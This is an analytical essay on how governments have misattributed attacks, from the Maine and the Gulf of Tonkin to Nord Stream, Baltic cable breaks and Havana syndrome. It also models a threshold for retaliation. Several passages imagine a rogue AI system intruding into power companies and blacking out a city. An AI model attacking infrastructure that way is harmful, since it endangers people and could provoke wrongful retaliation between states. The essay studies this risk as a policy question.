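Zelenskyy at first insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian, then said he did not know for certain what had happened. In September 2023 the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that experts working for Polish prosecutors had identified the missile as a Ukrainian S-300. Duda said in 2025 that Zelenskyy had pressed him to blame Russia immediately. An ally under attack may have its own reasons to want a quick accusation, even if it believes the accusation.

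NATO leaders surely wanted to avoid a war with Russia, which could have inclined them to accept the reassuring answer, but the later Polish finding agreed with theirs. Stoltenberg also continued to hold Russia ultimately responsible, because Ukraine would not have been firing interceptors if Russia had not attacked it. Leaders could therefore correct the attribution without excusing Russia, which probably made the correction easier to accept.

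In the blackout case, investigators would have no radar track. If they found a model built in the rival's country, they would, like the Polish foreign ministry at midnight, know where the weapon was made but not who had used it. The provider's logs could settle that question, but investigators would need the company's cooperation to get them, whereas Poland could rely on its allies' radar.

### Nord Stream

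Seven weeks before Przewodów, on 26 September 2022, explosions ruptured the Nord Stream pipelines, built to carry Russian gas under the Baltic Sea to Germany. The next day an adviser to Zelenskyy called the explosions a Russian terrorist attack, and Poland's prime minister linked them to Russia's escalation of the war. NATO condemned the sabotage without naming a culprit, and its members increased naval patrols. Russia blamed American and British intelligence services.

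German prosecutors have since accused a group of Ukrainians of using forged identity papers to rent a yacht, sailing from Rostock and placing at least four bombs of 14 to 27 kilograms on the pipelines, 70 to 80 metres down. Serhii Kuznetsov went on trial in Hamburg on 14 October 2026, according to Associated Press' *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026). He is the first person to stand trial over the bombing. AFP's *Ukraine ex-military officer stands trial over Nord Stream sabotage* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse him of leading a team of divers, an explosives expert and a boat captain.

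NV's *Ukrainian soldier Serhii Kuznetsov appears in Hamburg court over 2022 pipeline explosions* (2026) reports that Kuznetsov denies involvement. Cyprus Mail's *Lawyers at start of Nord Stream trial* (2026) reports that his lawyers also argue that blowing up Russian infrastructure may not have been a crime. Croatian police arrested a second suspect in August, and the court has planned hearings into February 2027.

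A court has yet to decide whether Kuznetsov took part, and even a conviction might not establish who sponsored the attack. Investigators have looked at whether Ukrainian state agencies were involved, and Zelenskyy denies that they were. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without charging anyone. After four years, the public has a well-supported account of how the attack happened, but nobody has shown publicly who ordered it.

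Western governments that suspected Russia did not retaliate for the explosions. Their restraint may have reflected patience, but they had also lost little. Russia had already stopped deliveries through the first pipeline in August, and the second had never entered service. European countries had imposed heavy sanctions on Russia over the invasion and were already trying to do without its gas.

The correction has been awkward in a different way, because suspicion moved from an enemy to a friend. Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia's invasion* (2026) suggests that the trial could test Berlin's support for Kyiv. The German government has declined to comment while the case is in court. If it had retaliated against Russia in 2022, it would have had a strong reason to keep prosecutors from investigating other suspects.

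### Ships, anchors and cables

On 8 October 2023 something damaged a gas pipeline and a telecommunications cable between Finland and Estonia. Many people suspected Russia. Within two weeks Finnish police had named a Chinese-owned container ship, the Newnew Polar Bear, and a few days later an anchor was lifted from the seabed beside the pipeline. In May 2025 prosecutors in Hong Kong charged the ship's captain with criminal damage.

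Two more cables broke in November 2024. The German and Finnish foreign ministers issued a joint statement that mentioned Russia's war and "hybrid warfare by malicious actors" in the same sentence, an implied accusation much like Panetta's over Shamoon. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that nobody believed the breaks were accidental. The suspected ship, the Yi Peng 3, was again Chinese. It waited at anchor between Denmark and Sweden for a month before China let European officials board as observers. Swedish accident investigators reported in April 2025 that they could not tell whether the crew had dragged the anchor deliberately.

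Finland moved faster on 25 December 2024, when a power cable to Estonia and several data cables failed. Its forces boarded the Eagle S, a tanker carrying Russian oil, within a day. Prosecutors charged three of its officers, but in October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case because the damage had happened outside Finnish territorial waters. Sweden seized another ship, the Vezhen, in January 2025 after a cable to Latvia broke. Eight days later the prosecutor ruled out sabotage and blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship.

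Investigators could usually find the ship within days because ships broadcast their positions and anchors leave tracks. Proving what the crew intended was much harder, and connecting the crew to Moscow was harder still. Ships break cables by accident worldwide every year, so a broken cable is weak evidence of sabotage even where tensions are high. A cluster of breaks is somewhat stronger evidence, though it may partly reflect that more people are now watching for them.

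Governments mostly acted against ships, and in January 2025 NATO began a patrol mission called Baltic Sentry. Patrols can deter saboteurs and may also make careless captains check their anchors, so they were worth having whether or not Russia was responsible. Suspecting Russia wrongly did little harm. After an unexplained blackout, changing passwords, isolating substations and searching developers' logs would have the same advantage.

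### Drones that may not have been there

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, Poland called for consultations under Article 4, and the alliance strengthened its defences in the east. Poland correctly identified the drones as Russian, although Russia denied having meant to hit Poland. Polish officials also said at first that a drone had damaged a house in the village of Wyryki, but it later emerged that a missile from a Polish fighter had probably done it.

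Less than two weeks later, Copenhagen's airport closed for almost four hours after reports of large drones. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called the incident the most serious attack on Danish critical infrastructure so far and said she could not rule out Russia. More sightings followed at other Danish airports, in Munich and in Belgium. Denmark's defence minister spoke of a professional actor but said he had no evidence of a Russian link. In October the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he suspected Russia was behind most of the drone flights over Germany.

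Investigators in these cases often could not confirm that a drone had been present. The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the specialist site Dronewatch reviewed about 60 European incidents from that autumn and found no conclusive evidence of a drone in most of them. People who have just heard about drones look up more, and at night they can mistake an aircraft or a star for one. Drones may still have been present in the unconfirmed cases, since a small drone is hard to detect and its pilot can leave with it.

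The Danish government banned civilian drone flights for several days around a European summit, and neighbouring countries lent equipment and personnel. None of these governments retaliated against Russia over the airport sightings.

Their suspicion was still reasonable. European investigators had tied Russian military intelligence to parcels that caught fire in depots in Germany, Britain and Poland in 2024, and Russian drones had just crossed into Poland. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a Polish railway line used for supplies to Ukraine. Within days Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, identified two suspects who he said worked for Russian intelligence, and Poland closed its last Russian consulate.

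But a real campaign also makes the rival an obvious suspect in every accident. If the rival in the blockade had already broken into three power companies, analysts would be right to suspect it of a fourth intrusion, which would make a rogue AI's attack especially hard to recognise.

### Havana syndrome

The US government once acted against a suspect before its investigators had established what had happened or who had done it. From late 2016, American diplomats in Havana reported headaches, dizziness and hearing loss. In August 2017, Secretary of State Rex Tillerson said they had suffered "health attacks" and held the Cuban authorities responsible for finding out who was behind them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tillerson says diplomats in Havana suffered 'health attacks'* (2017).

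On 29 September 2017 Washington withdrew most of its embassy staff from Havana. In a briefing that day, archived by the A-Mark Foundation, State Department officials admitted that investigators could not determine "who or what" was causing the attacks. Four days later the department expelled 15 Cuban officials without accusing Cuba of the attacks. Tillerson (2017) said in *US Department Of State Expels Fifteen Officials From Cuba's Embassy In Washington* that they were expelled because Cuba had failed to protect diplomats as the Vienna Convention requires.

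President Trump went further later that month, saying "I do believe Cuba is responsible" (Washington Examiner, *Trump blames Cuba for attacks on US diplomats*). Others in Washington apparently disagreed. WOLA, which campaigns on US policy in Latin America, cited a press report in which an unnamed source said that no one believed the Cubans were responsible. In January 2018, State Department official Palmieri (2018) told the Senate that the government still did not know who or what had caused the injuries.

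The Conversation's *Is Trump using health attacks on US diplomats in Havana* compares the expulsions to the Red Queen's justice in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the sentence comes before the trial. It also notes that Senator Marco Rubio, a longstanding opponent of better relations with Cuba, had been demanding them since August. The incident gave people who already wanted a break with Cuba an argument for one. In the *Declaration of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Cuba*, Cuba protested that the expulsions were unwarranted.

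Governments could use this legal reasoning again after an attack by an AI. A government that can't show that a rival ordered the attack might punish the rival for failing to stop it, because the servers or the developer were in the rival's territory. This can be fair if the rival knew about the attack and did nothing. But a government could also use the reasoning to punish a state without establishing who directed the attack.

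Suspicion later moved to Russia. William Burns, who became CIA director in 2021, expected his analysts to find that Russia was responsible, and changed his mind only gradually as they found no evidence that it was. An intelligence official quoted by the broadcaster KION said "many of us were surprised by the results".

The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023) reports that five agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible for the incidents, and two judged it "unlikely" with low confidence. It traces part of the original mistake to early medical opinions that the diplomats had a new pattern of injuries resembling brain trauma. Later research did not support those opinions, but by then they had persuaded intelligence officers that natural causes were unlikely and had shaped how the agencies approached the inquiry.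 This problem is related to the layering that the WMD Commission found in the intelligence on Iraq.

One of the doubtful agencies cited American intelligence's failure to detect some adversaries' activities as an important reason for its low confidence. The failure to find evidence against Russia therefore did less to clear it than it seemed to. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) describes how two agencies had moved further from the majority by January 2025. One judged, with low confidence, that there was a "roughly even" chance that a foreign actor had used a new weapon on a small number of the victims. The other, also with low confidence, gave similar odds that such a weapon existed but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported incidents.

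In June 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, rescinded both assessments. Her office said, among other criticisms, that they had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study (Lillis, *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*). The Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee called the work "deliberately manufactured" (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairman Crawford Statement on Director Gabbard's Recall*, 2026).

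These are serious criticisms, but rescinding an assessment that cleared Russia is not evidence that Russia was responsible. Official language has still moved in that direction. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, has renamed its "Anomalous Health Incidents" team "Directed Energy Bio-Effects", so the name now includes one of the disputed explanations.

At the end of 2026, ten years after the first symptoms, Americans still disagreed about whether there had been an attack. Marschner (2026), in *Un mal mystérieux frappe de nouveaux responsables américains*, relays one journalist's report of at least six new suspected cases at a military hospital. In December the television producers Michael Rey and Oriana Zill de Granados published a book arguing that a foreign adversary had used an energy weapon and that parts of the US government had covered up the evidence. They discuss it in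 WXXI News' *'The Havana Syndrome' authors detail mysterious attacks on U.S. diplomats and spies* (2026).

### Quick suspicion, slower action

| Case | First suspect, and how soon | State of the evidence | Action against the suspected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Przewodów | Russia, within hours | Ukrainian missile, probable within a day | Ambassador summoned |
| Nord Stream | Russia, the next day | Ukrainian defendant on trial after four years; sponsor unknown | None specific to the explosions |
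| Baltic cables | Russia, usually within days | Ships identified; intent mostly unproven | None; ships seized |
| Airport drones, 2025 | Russia, within a day | Many sightings unconfirmed | None |
| Havana syndrome | Cuba, named by Trump about ten months after the first reports; later Russia | Cause still disputed after ten years | 15 Cuban officials expelled; none against Russia |

In the four European cases, politicians voiced suspicion almost at once, but no government used force or imposed a serious new punishment because of it. Governments may have been waiting for evidence. Przewodów supports this explanation best, because leaders refused to say more than they knew even though two people had died on NATO territory. Governments may instead have waited because the harm was small or because retaliating against a nuclear power would have been very dangerous. The Cuban case is consistent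 with this concern about retaliation, since Washington punished Cuba, which had far less power than Russia to hurt the United States, without establishing what had happened.

The two readings are more compatible than they first appear. Let *B* be what a government gains by punishing a guilty state now instead of waiting, and *C* what it loses by punishing an innocent one. If *p* is the probability that the suspect is guilty, acting now is worthwhile only when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that *p* must exceed *C* / (*B* + *C*). The government should be more than 90% sure if *C* is nine times *B*, but only more than 20% sure if *C* is a quarter of *B*. A leader who thinks *C* is larger relative to *B* for Russia than for Cuba can therefore sincerely insist on evidence against Russia and ask for much less against Cuba.

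Real leaders don't calculate like this, and domestic politics can make a mistaken punishment seem less damaging than it is. Trump had also begun tightening policy towards Cuba before the public heard about the illnesses, which may explain the expulsions as much as Cuba's weakness does. But the formula shows how a blackout would differ. Waiting did little harm in most of these cases because the pipelines were not delivering gas and the drones had flown away. If hospitals were losing power and officials expected a second attack, *B* would be larger. Tripling it in the first example lowers the required certainty from 90% to 75%, and an analyst in a crisis might already be 75% sure of the wrong answer.

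The Przewodów incident also did not test how long leaders could withhold blame. They held back for less than a day before radar evidence gave them an answer they could accept. If the evidence had taken as long as it did over Nord Stream, they would have had to keep refusing to blame Russia for weeks, with two Polish citizens dead and an ally insisting that it already knew who was responsible.

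## Wars begun or widened over misread incidents

None of the recent incidents, from Przewodów to the Danish airports, led to war. But the United States has twice used force after blaming an enemy for an attack that probably never happened. In 1898 a naval court concluded that a mine had destroyed the battleship *Maine* in Havana, and war with Spain followed. In 1964 American aircraft bombed North Vietnam over a torpedo attack that had not happened. The Correlates of War project, a dataset many political scientists use, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. The wars with Spain and North Vietnam are the best-known cases that followed an honest mistake about an attack, so such wars seem to be rare.

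### The *Maine*

Cuban rebels had been fighting for independence from Spain since 1895. Spain responded by forcing civilians into guarded areas, where more than 100,000 died, and American newspapers covered their suffering in lurid detail. After riots in Havana in January 1898, President William McKinley sent the *Maine* to protect Americans there. On the evening of 15 February the ship exploded at its mooring, killing 266 men.

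At first, not everyone suspected Spain. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Maine* describes how Spanish officials helped rescue the survivors and the captain, Charles Sigsbee, telegraphed that "public opinion should be suspended until further report". Two large New York newspapers blamed Spain anyway.

The navy's court of inquiry reported five weeks later. Its main evidence was a section of keel and bottom plating that had been pushed up about 30 feet into an upside-down V. The court thought only a mine under the hull could have done this, and that the mine had then set off the ship's ammunition magazines. It said it could not establish who was responsible, but most of the public assumed Spain was behind the mine.

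Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had led the development of the American nuclear navy, re-examined the case in *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed* (1976) and was scathing about the inquiry. The court had relied on divers working in muddy water and consulted no outside experts. It had let Sigsbee sit in and question witnesses, although his own conduct was at issue. It had not called the navy's chief of steam engineering, who thought a magazine had exploded.

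In 1911 engineers built a dam around the wreck and pumped out the water. The first court's key evidence for a mine had been the bent keel, but a second naval board now decided that the exploding magazines had bent it. The board still blamed a mine, which it placed about 45 feet further back, where it had found plates bent inwards. Rickover suggests, while calling it speculation, that the board did not want to ask whether the nation had made a grave error.

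Two specialists in explosions, Ib Hansen and Robert Price, studied the 1911 photographs for Rickover. They found none of the tearing that a mine should have left in the plates, and thought the rush of water or the magazine explosion could have bent the plates. They considered the most likely cause to be a fire that started by itself in a coal bunker and heated the powder in the adjacent magazine.

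Whether a coal fire destroyed the *Maine* is still in dispute. Cox (2018), in *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!*, notes that both naval boards ruled out a bunker fire, that both had members who had dealt with such fires, and that the ship's coal may have been less prone to catch fire than Rickover assumed. An enthusiasts' page, *Analysis of Theories on How the U.S.S. Maine Was Lost*, asserts that no warship had ever blown up this way, but Cox says other navies had lost ships to such fires. Cox, who directed the navy's history office, still considers a mine highly unlikely and some internal cause more probable.

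There is even less reason to think that Spain ordered an attack. Its government had an interest in avoiding war with a much stronger country, and Cox reports that its correspondence shows real concern that Americans would blame it. Spain's investigators quickly concluded that a bunker fire was responsible. They pointed out that nobody had found the cables needed to set off a mine electrically, and that the water had been too calm for the ship to drift onto one.

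Spain also offered to let impartial experts determine the cause of the explosion and promised in advance to accept their answer. When McKinley asked Congress for authority to use force on 11 April, he mentioned this offer and said he had not replied. He also argued that the explosion, whatever its external cause, proved that Spain could not keep an American ship safe in Havana. Washington used similar reasoning when it expelled the Cuban officials in 2017.

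### The Gulf of Tonkin, hour by hour

In the summer of 1964, South Vietnamese commandos were raiding the North Vietnamese coast under a secret American plan. An American destroyer, the *Maddox*, was sailing along the same coast to collect radio and radar signals. Different officers ran the two programmes, but North Vietnam believed they were one operation.

On 2 August North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) treats this first attack as beyond doubt. President Lyndon Johnson did not retaliate, but sent the *Maddox* back with a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*. After another commando raid on the night of 3 August, North Vietnam wrongly accused both destroyers of taking part. By then each side expected the other to attack.

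The fullest account of the next night is *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, by NSA historian Robert Hanyok. It compares the ships' reports with what American listening stations had picked up. Times in the table are local to the Gulf.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 August, 18:15 | A listening station at Phu Bai in South Vietnam warns of a possible naval operation against the destroyers |
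| 18:40 | Phu Bai adds that three North Vietnamese boats have orders to "make ready for military operations" |
| About 20:00 | The *Maddox* detects vessels more than 40 miles away on radar, and later loses them |
| 21:34 | A new contact appears 9,800 yards away, closing at nearly 40 knots |
| 21:37 | The contact seems to turn away, and officers take this for the end of a torpedo run |
| 21:40 | The destroyers open fire. At almost the same minute, Phu Bai reports that one of the three boats is damaged and about to be towed home |
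| 22:01–23:35 | The *Turner Joy* fires most of its more than 300 rounds as both ships dodge over two dozen supposed torpedoes |
| Within the next hour | The commander, Captain John Herrick, reports that the action "leaves many doubts" |
| 5 August, by about 02:30 | Johnson approves air strikes |
| 02:33 | The NSA issues a translation that seems to confirm the battle |
| 07:00 | The order to strike reaches the Pacific command |
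| 10:30 | Aircraft take off from the carrier *Ticonderoga* |

The sailors had been told to expect an attack, and their instruments repeatedly seemed to show one. Radar contacts appeared from all directions and vanished after a few sweeps. Sonar operators reported torpedo after torpedo, until Herrick and his officers realised that they were hearing their own propellers, whose noise reflected off the rudders each time a ship turned. James Stockdale, a navy pilot overhead, later wrote that he had seen "nothing but black sea and American firepower".

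Herrick's doubts might have stopped the retaliation if Washington had not also had the intercepts. In the first intercept, the Vietnamese phrase that Phu Bai translated as "military operations" can also mean a long march or a voyage, and the message did not mention a target. Navy analysts at San Miguel in the Philippines thought the same message was about refuelling a damaged boat. They gave it a low priority because this seemed routine, so their version came out about two hours after the shooting had stopped.

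The NSA's later translation was worse than San Miguel's. It said that a North Vietnamese officer had reported shooting down two aircraft and that his side had "sacrificed two ships". San Miguel's version said "two comrades", which probably referred to men killed on 2 August. The NSA had also combined two separate messages. The first reached the listening station at 22:50, barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Hanyok thinks its contents probably predated the battle they supposedly described, because the message would have taken time to write, encrypt and pass along. The NSA analysts were unsure what it referred to, and they decided by what Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss", because the time of the intercept roughly matched the time of the fighting.

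In Washington the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the military chiefs listed five reasons for believing in the attack. Two were sightings of lights. Two more came from the same faulty translation of a single intercept, which they had counted twice. The fifth was that the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, also believed in the attack, but his opinion was not separate evidence. Analysts of Iraqi weapons later made a similar mistake when they took repetition for corroboration.

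The Americans should have given more weight to the lack of intercepted attack messages on the night of 4 August. On 2 August they had intercepted the attackers' orders and reports of the *Maddox*'s position, but on the 4th they intercepted no such messages. When it became clear that the boats in the original warning had been doing salvage work, the NSA suggested that other boats had come from a base further south. The boats stationed there carried no torpedoes, and they would have had to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour, 58% above their top speed, to reach the place where the *Maddox* first detected them.

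Hanyok found no conspiracy to invent an attack, but he concluded that NSA staff afterwards gave officials only the evidence that supported one. The agency's main chronology of the incident used six of 59 relevant intelligence reports. His colleague Louis Giles, NSA's policy director, disputed that the agency kept the full picture from decision-makers in *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), but accepted that Hanyok had strengthened the case against a second attack. Hanyok defended himself in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

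A few people still think the second attack was real. An article in the naval magazine Proceedings (2010) cites two pilots who saw gun flashes on the water and witnesses who believed they had seen the lights of fast boats. Two destroyers were firing in the dark, so these sightings are weak evidence against a whole night of intercepts about towing and fuel.

The correction took decades to reach the public. Hanyok published his study in a classified journal in 2001, and the NSA released it in 2005 only after a researcher, Matthew Aid, campaigned for it. According to History News Network, senior officials had reportedly feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq.

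### Would the wars have come anyway?

On 7 August 1964 Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which let Johnson use military force in Southeast Asia as he saw fit. Only two senators voted against it. Officials had drafted a similar text in June and shelved it because Johnson wanted to look moderate before the November election. George Ball, then under secretary of state, later said many of his colleagues had been looking for any excuse to start bombing. Hanyok points out that the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, soon gave them real excuses, including attacks on an American air base in November and on officers' quarters in Saigon at Christmas. Sustained bombing of the North began only after another attack, at Pleiku in February 1965.

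The historian Fredrik Logevall argues in *Choosing War* (1999) that the wider war was avoidable. In his account, Johnson had real alternatives into early 1965, and allies and senior Democrats would have welcomed a withdrawal. On this view, the resolution mattered because it made escalation easier.

The bombing of 5 August itself is easier to blame on the mistake. Johnson had not retaliated after a real attack on 2 August, and he ordered the bombing only after false reports of a second one. Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the presidential race, would have criticized him for ignoring a second attack, but that political pressure also depended on the false reports.

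Historians are similarly divided over 1898. The encyclopedia entry *Maine, U.S.S., Sinking of the* holds that the United States and Spain were heading for conflict over Cuba with or without the explosion. Historical Thinking Matters' *Spanish-American War* summarises Walter LaFeber's view that McKinley made a calculated decision to protect American interests and was not simply carried along by the press. Historical Thinking Matters also presents Louis Pérez, who stresses that American governments had long wanted to dominate the island. Teaching American History's *The Spanish-American War* notes that the *Maine* was not among the four grounds McKinley gave when he asked Congress for authority to intervene.

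By contrast, Silbey (2017), in *A Match is Nothing Without a Fuse*, stresses that the Senate approved intervention by only 42 votes to 35, so four senators could have reversed the result. This emphasis probably overstates the opposition to war. Three days earlier the Senate had passed a stronger version by 67 to 21, and some of those who voted against the final version wanted Congress to go further and recognise the rebels' government. Silbey nevertheless agrees that a long series of earlier choices had left McKinley few options, including the rebels' decision to refuse Spain's offer of self-government, which might have kept the peace if they had accepted it.

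Rickover thought there was a slim chance that an honest finding of "cause unknown" would have prevented the war. Spain had begun to give Cuba self-government, and its ambassador thought relations with Washington were improving.

These positions can be reconciled. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war over Cuba was 70% without the explosion and 95% with it. War would have been likely either way, but the explosion would still have cut the chance of peace from 30% to 5%. The Naval History and Heritage Command takes roughly this view when it calls the sinking a catalyst and not the cause.

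### Attacks staged to order

Sometimes the accuser knows the accusation is false. On 18 September 1931 Japanese officers set off a small explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in north-eastern China. They blamed Chinese soldiers, and the Japanese army went on to occupy all of Manchuria. The officers had acted without orders from the government in Tokyo, which later accepted the conquest.

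On 26 November 1939 the Soviet Union announced that Finnish artillery had killed four of its soldiers at the border village of Mainila. Finland denied it, said its guns were out of range and proposed a joint investigation. Soviet forces invaded four days later. Most historians now think that the Soviets either fired the shells themselves or invented the shelling.

Better attribution would not have prevented either invasion, because the people who ordered them did not want to know who was responsible. A government in this position would not need to stage an incident if a rogue AI blacked out one of its cities. It could blame the rival and refuse to let anyone examine the evidence. But a refusal does not prove bad faith, since McKinley also ignored an offer of independent experts and may well have believed his own naval court.

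On 26 June 1941, four days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, unidentified aircraft bombed the Hungarian city of Kassa. Hungary blamed the Soviets and was at war with them the next day. Historians still disagree about whose aircraft they were. Some Hungarian leaders already wanted to join the invasion, so they had little reason to look closely at who was responsible.

### Dogger Bank

In October 1904, during its war with Japan, Russia sent its Baltic fleet to the Far East under Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky. Russian agents had warned him that Japanese torpedo boats might be waiting in the North Sea, thousands of miles from Japan. *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905) conveyed to Washington the report of the international commission that later worked out what had happened.

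At about eight in the evening on 21 October, a Russian transport that had fallen behind with engine trouble fired on a Swedish ship and other vessels. It then radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it "on all sides". Rozhestvensky calculated that these boats could reach him at about one in the morning. Around that time his lookouts saw a green rocket, a British fishing fleet's signal to its own boats, and then an unlit vessel that they took for a torpedo boat. The Russians fired for ten to twelve minutes. They sank a trawler, killed two fishermen, wounded six and hit one of their own cruisers, the *Aurora*, which may have been the vessel that first alarmed them.

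Another Russian admiral had passed the same trawlers shortly before. He turned a searchlight on them, saw that they were harmless and sailed on.

The shooting outraged the British public. Britain was Japan's ally, and the Royal Navy prepared to intercept the Russian fleet. France then suggested an international inquiry, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration recounts, and Britain and Russia agreed. Admirals from Britain, Russia, the United States, France and Austria-Hungary sat on the commission. In February 1905 a majority found that there had been no torpedo boats and that Rozhestvensky was not justified in opening fire. The Russian member dissented. The commissioners also stated that their findings did not discredit Rozhestvensky's military ability or humanity, which made the report easier for Russia to accept. Russia paid compensation, and the crisis ended.

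The commission was only partly responsible for the peace. Russia was losing one war and was in no position to fight another, and Britain had identified its attacker correctly, since everyone knew whose ships had fired. Britain still needed to know whether the Russians had meant to kill British fishermen, and the inquiry gave it four months in which it did not have to act as if they had.

### What the mistakes had in common

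| Incident | Probable cause | Time until retaliation | Inquiry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Maine*, 1898 | Accident inside the ship | 65 days, to the blockade of Cuba | American and Spanish inquiries disagreed; Spain's offer of neutral experts went unanswered | War |
| Dogger Bank, 1904 | Russian panic | No British retaliation | International, with both sides as members | Compensation |
| Tonkin, 4 August 1964 | False radar and sonar contacts | About 13 hours | None before the air strikes | Air strikes and a wider war |
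| Tonkin, 18 September 1964 | Probably false radar contacts | No retaliation | American search for wreckage | No action |

The case in the last row is the closest to a controlled experiment, because Johnson faced the same enemy and had the same kind of evidence as in the August incident. Six weeks after that incident, two other American destroyers in the same gulf fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The Pentagon began planning air strikes but also ordered a search of the area for the next morning. The searchers found no wreckage or oil slick, and Johnson did not retaliate. The search can't be the whole explanation, because he already had his resolution from Congress and may have become warier of such reports.

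In all four incidents people expected a particular enemy, and in August 1964 the Americans had good reason to. Expectation alone therefore does not explain why only two of the mistakes led to retaliation. In both of those cases many powerful people already favoured action, mainly in Congress and the press in 1898, and in the administration in 1964.

Haste mattered a great deal in the August incident. Ray Cline, then a deputy director of the CIA, recalled of the demand for intercepts, "They didn't want anybody to take any time to analyze it." But the case of the *Maine* shows that more time is not always enough. The United States had nine weeks between the explosion and the blockade, and used them for an inquiry that Spain had no reason to trust and that reached the wrong conclusion. At Przewodów, by contrast, NATO had good radar evidence within a day. The evidence available and who was allowed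 to examine it seem to have mattered at least as much as how long investigators had.

An inquiry that both sides trust may be a sign that both want peace. Britain and Russia accepted one because neither wanted to fight. Spain wanted one in 1898, but it needed the agreement of the United States, whose government was under heavy pressure to intervene. In the blockade dispute, a joint inquiry into the blackout would be most useful if both leaders wanted a way out, but they would be least likely to agree to one if either wanted a reason to attack.

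### What so few cases can't show

Nobody can tell from these cases how often a mistake leads to war, because that would require a count of every time a government blamed the wrong state for an attack, including the times when nothing happened. Historians have written far more about August 1964 than about September. Mistakes that ended quietly are badly under-represented, which makes misattribution look more dangerous than it is. Wars that began with a mistake nobody has discovered would make it look less dangerous. For example, without Hanyok's access to classified intercepts, people might still disagree about whether the second Tonkin attack happened.

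The same country also made both of the mistakes that led to force, and both times it was much stronger than the state it blamed. Leaders who expected to win easily had less reason to check. Dogger Bank, the only incident between two great powers, ended in restraint. That is mildly reassuring about the blockade dispute, but it is a single case, and there was never any doubt about who had fired. None of these incidents involved two states that could destroy each other with nuclear weapons.

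If the usual accounts are right, there was no enemy operation behind the sinking of the *Maine* or the radar contacts of 4 August. In that respect the two American mistakes resemble a rogue AI attack more closely than any false flag does. With no culprit to find, investigators could have cleared Spain or North Vietnam only by accepting that nobody had ordered an attack. Accepting this would be even harder with a rogue AI, because the intrusion would be real.

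## Whether a wrongly blamed intrusion would lead to retaliation between states

Some governments that suspected the wrong enemy attacked it, as the United States did after the false reports from the Gulf of Tonkin, but many held back. Under the rule that helped explain Przewodów and Havana, a government can expect to gain from retaliating only if the probability of guilt exceeds *C* / (*B* + *C*), where *B* is the gain from answering a guilty state and *C* is the loss from striking an innocent one. If *B* is 1 and *C* is 4, the threshold is 80%. A government that is 75% sure would expect to lose 0.25 by striking (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25), while one that is 85% sure would expect to gain 0.25.

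A crisis can raise suspicion above this threshold. In the earlier illustration, the analyst's starting suspicion of the rival was 70% in normal times and 90% during the blockade. With an 80% threshold, the government would wait in normal times, but in the crisis it would be ready to strike before anyone had examined the electricity company's computers. Two strong clues pointing to a rogue AI would then be needed to bring its suspicion back below 80%.

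Even a government that applies the rule perfectly will sometimes retaliate against an innocent state. If it retaliates in 20 cases, is 85% sure of the culprit in each, and is right 85% of the time when it is that sure, it will retaliate against the wrong state about three times.

The threshold also depends on the response. If *C* equals *B* for a small cyber operation, the government needs to be only 50% sure, so at 70% it would launch the cyber operation but not the air strike. Between nuclear powers, *C* might be 99 times *B*, which gives a threshold of 99%. Striking a guilty nuclear power could also start a war, so *B* can even be negative, in which case no amount of certainty would justify retaliation.

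### Deterring several suspects at once

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, extend this reasoning to a government with several possible attackers, all of whom know that it makes mistakes. Their model has five steps:

1. At most one potential attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it.
2. The government sees a signal, which may be nothing unusual or may suggest a particular attacker. It can miss a real attack, see an attack that never happened or identify the wrong attacker.
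3. It combines the signal with what it expects of each suspect and works out how likely each one is to be guilty.
4. It retaliates against any suspect whose probability of guilt exceeds its threshold, which is equivalent to *C* / (*B* + *C*).
5. The attackers foresee all this, and attack only if their gain outweighs the added risk of retaliation.

One result is that attackers can hide behind each other. If North Korea becomes more aggressive, any new attack looks more likely to be North Korean, so other states run less risk of retaliation and attack more too. Baliga and colleagues give the Olympic Destroyer attack as an example, in which Russian hackers used North Korea's reputation as cover. A bad reputation can also protect the state that has it. They suggest that the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for hacking traced to China partly because so many others have a reason to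 pose as Chinese.

Better detection does not always strengthen deterrence. In one example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and improves its ability to detect Israeli ones.

| Attacker | Iran misses the attack | Attack looks Israeli | Attack looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before the improvement | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 | Never |
| Israel, after the improvement | Never | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
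| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

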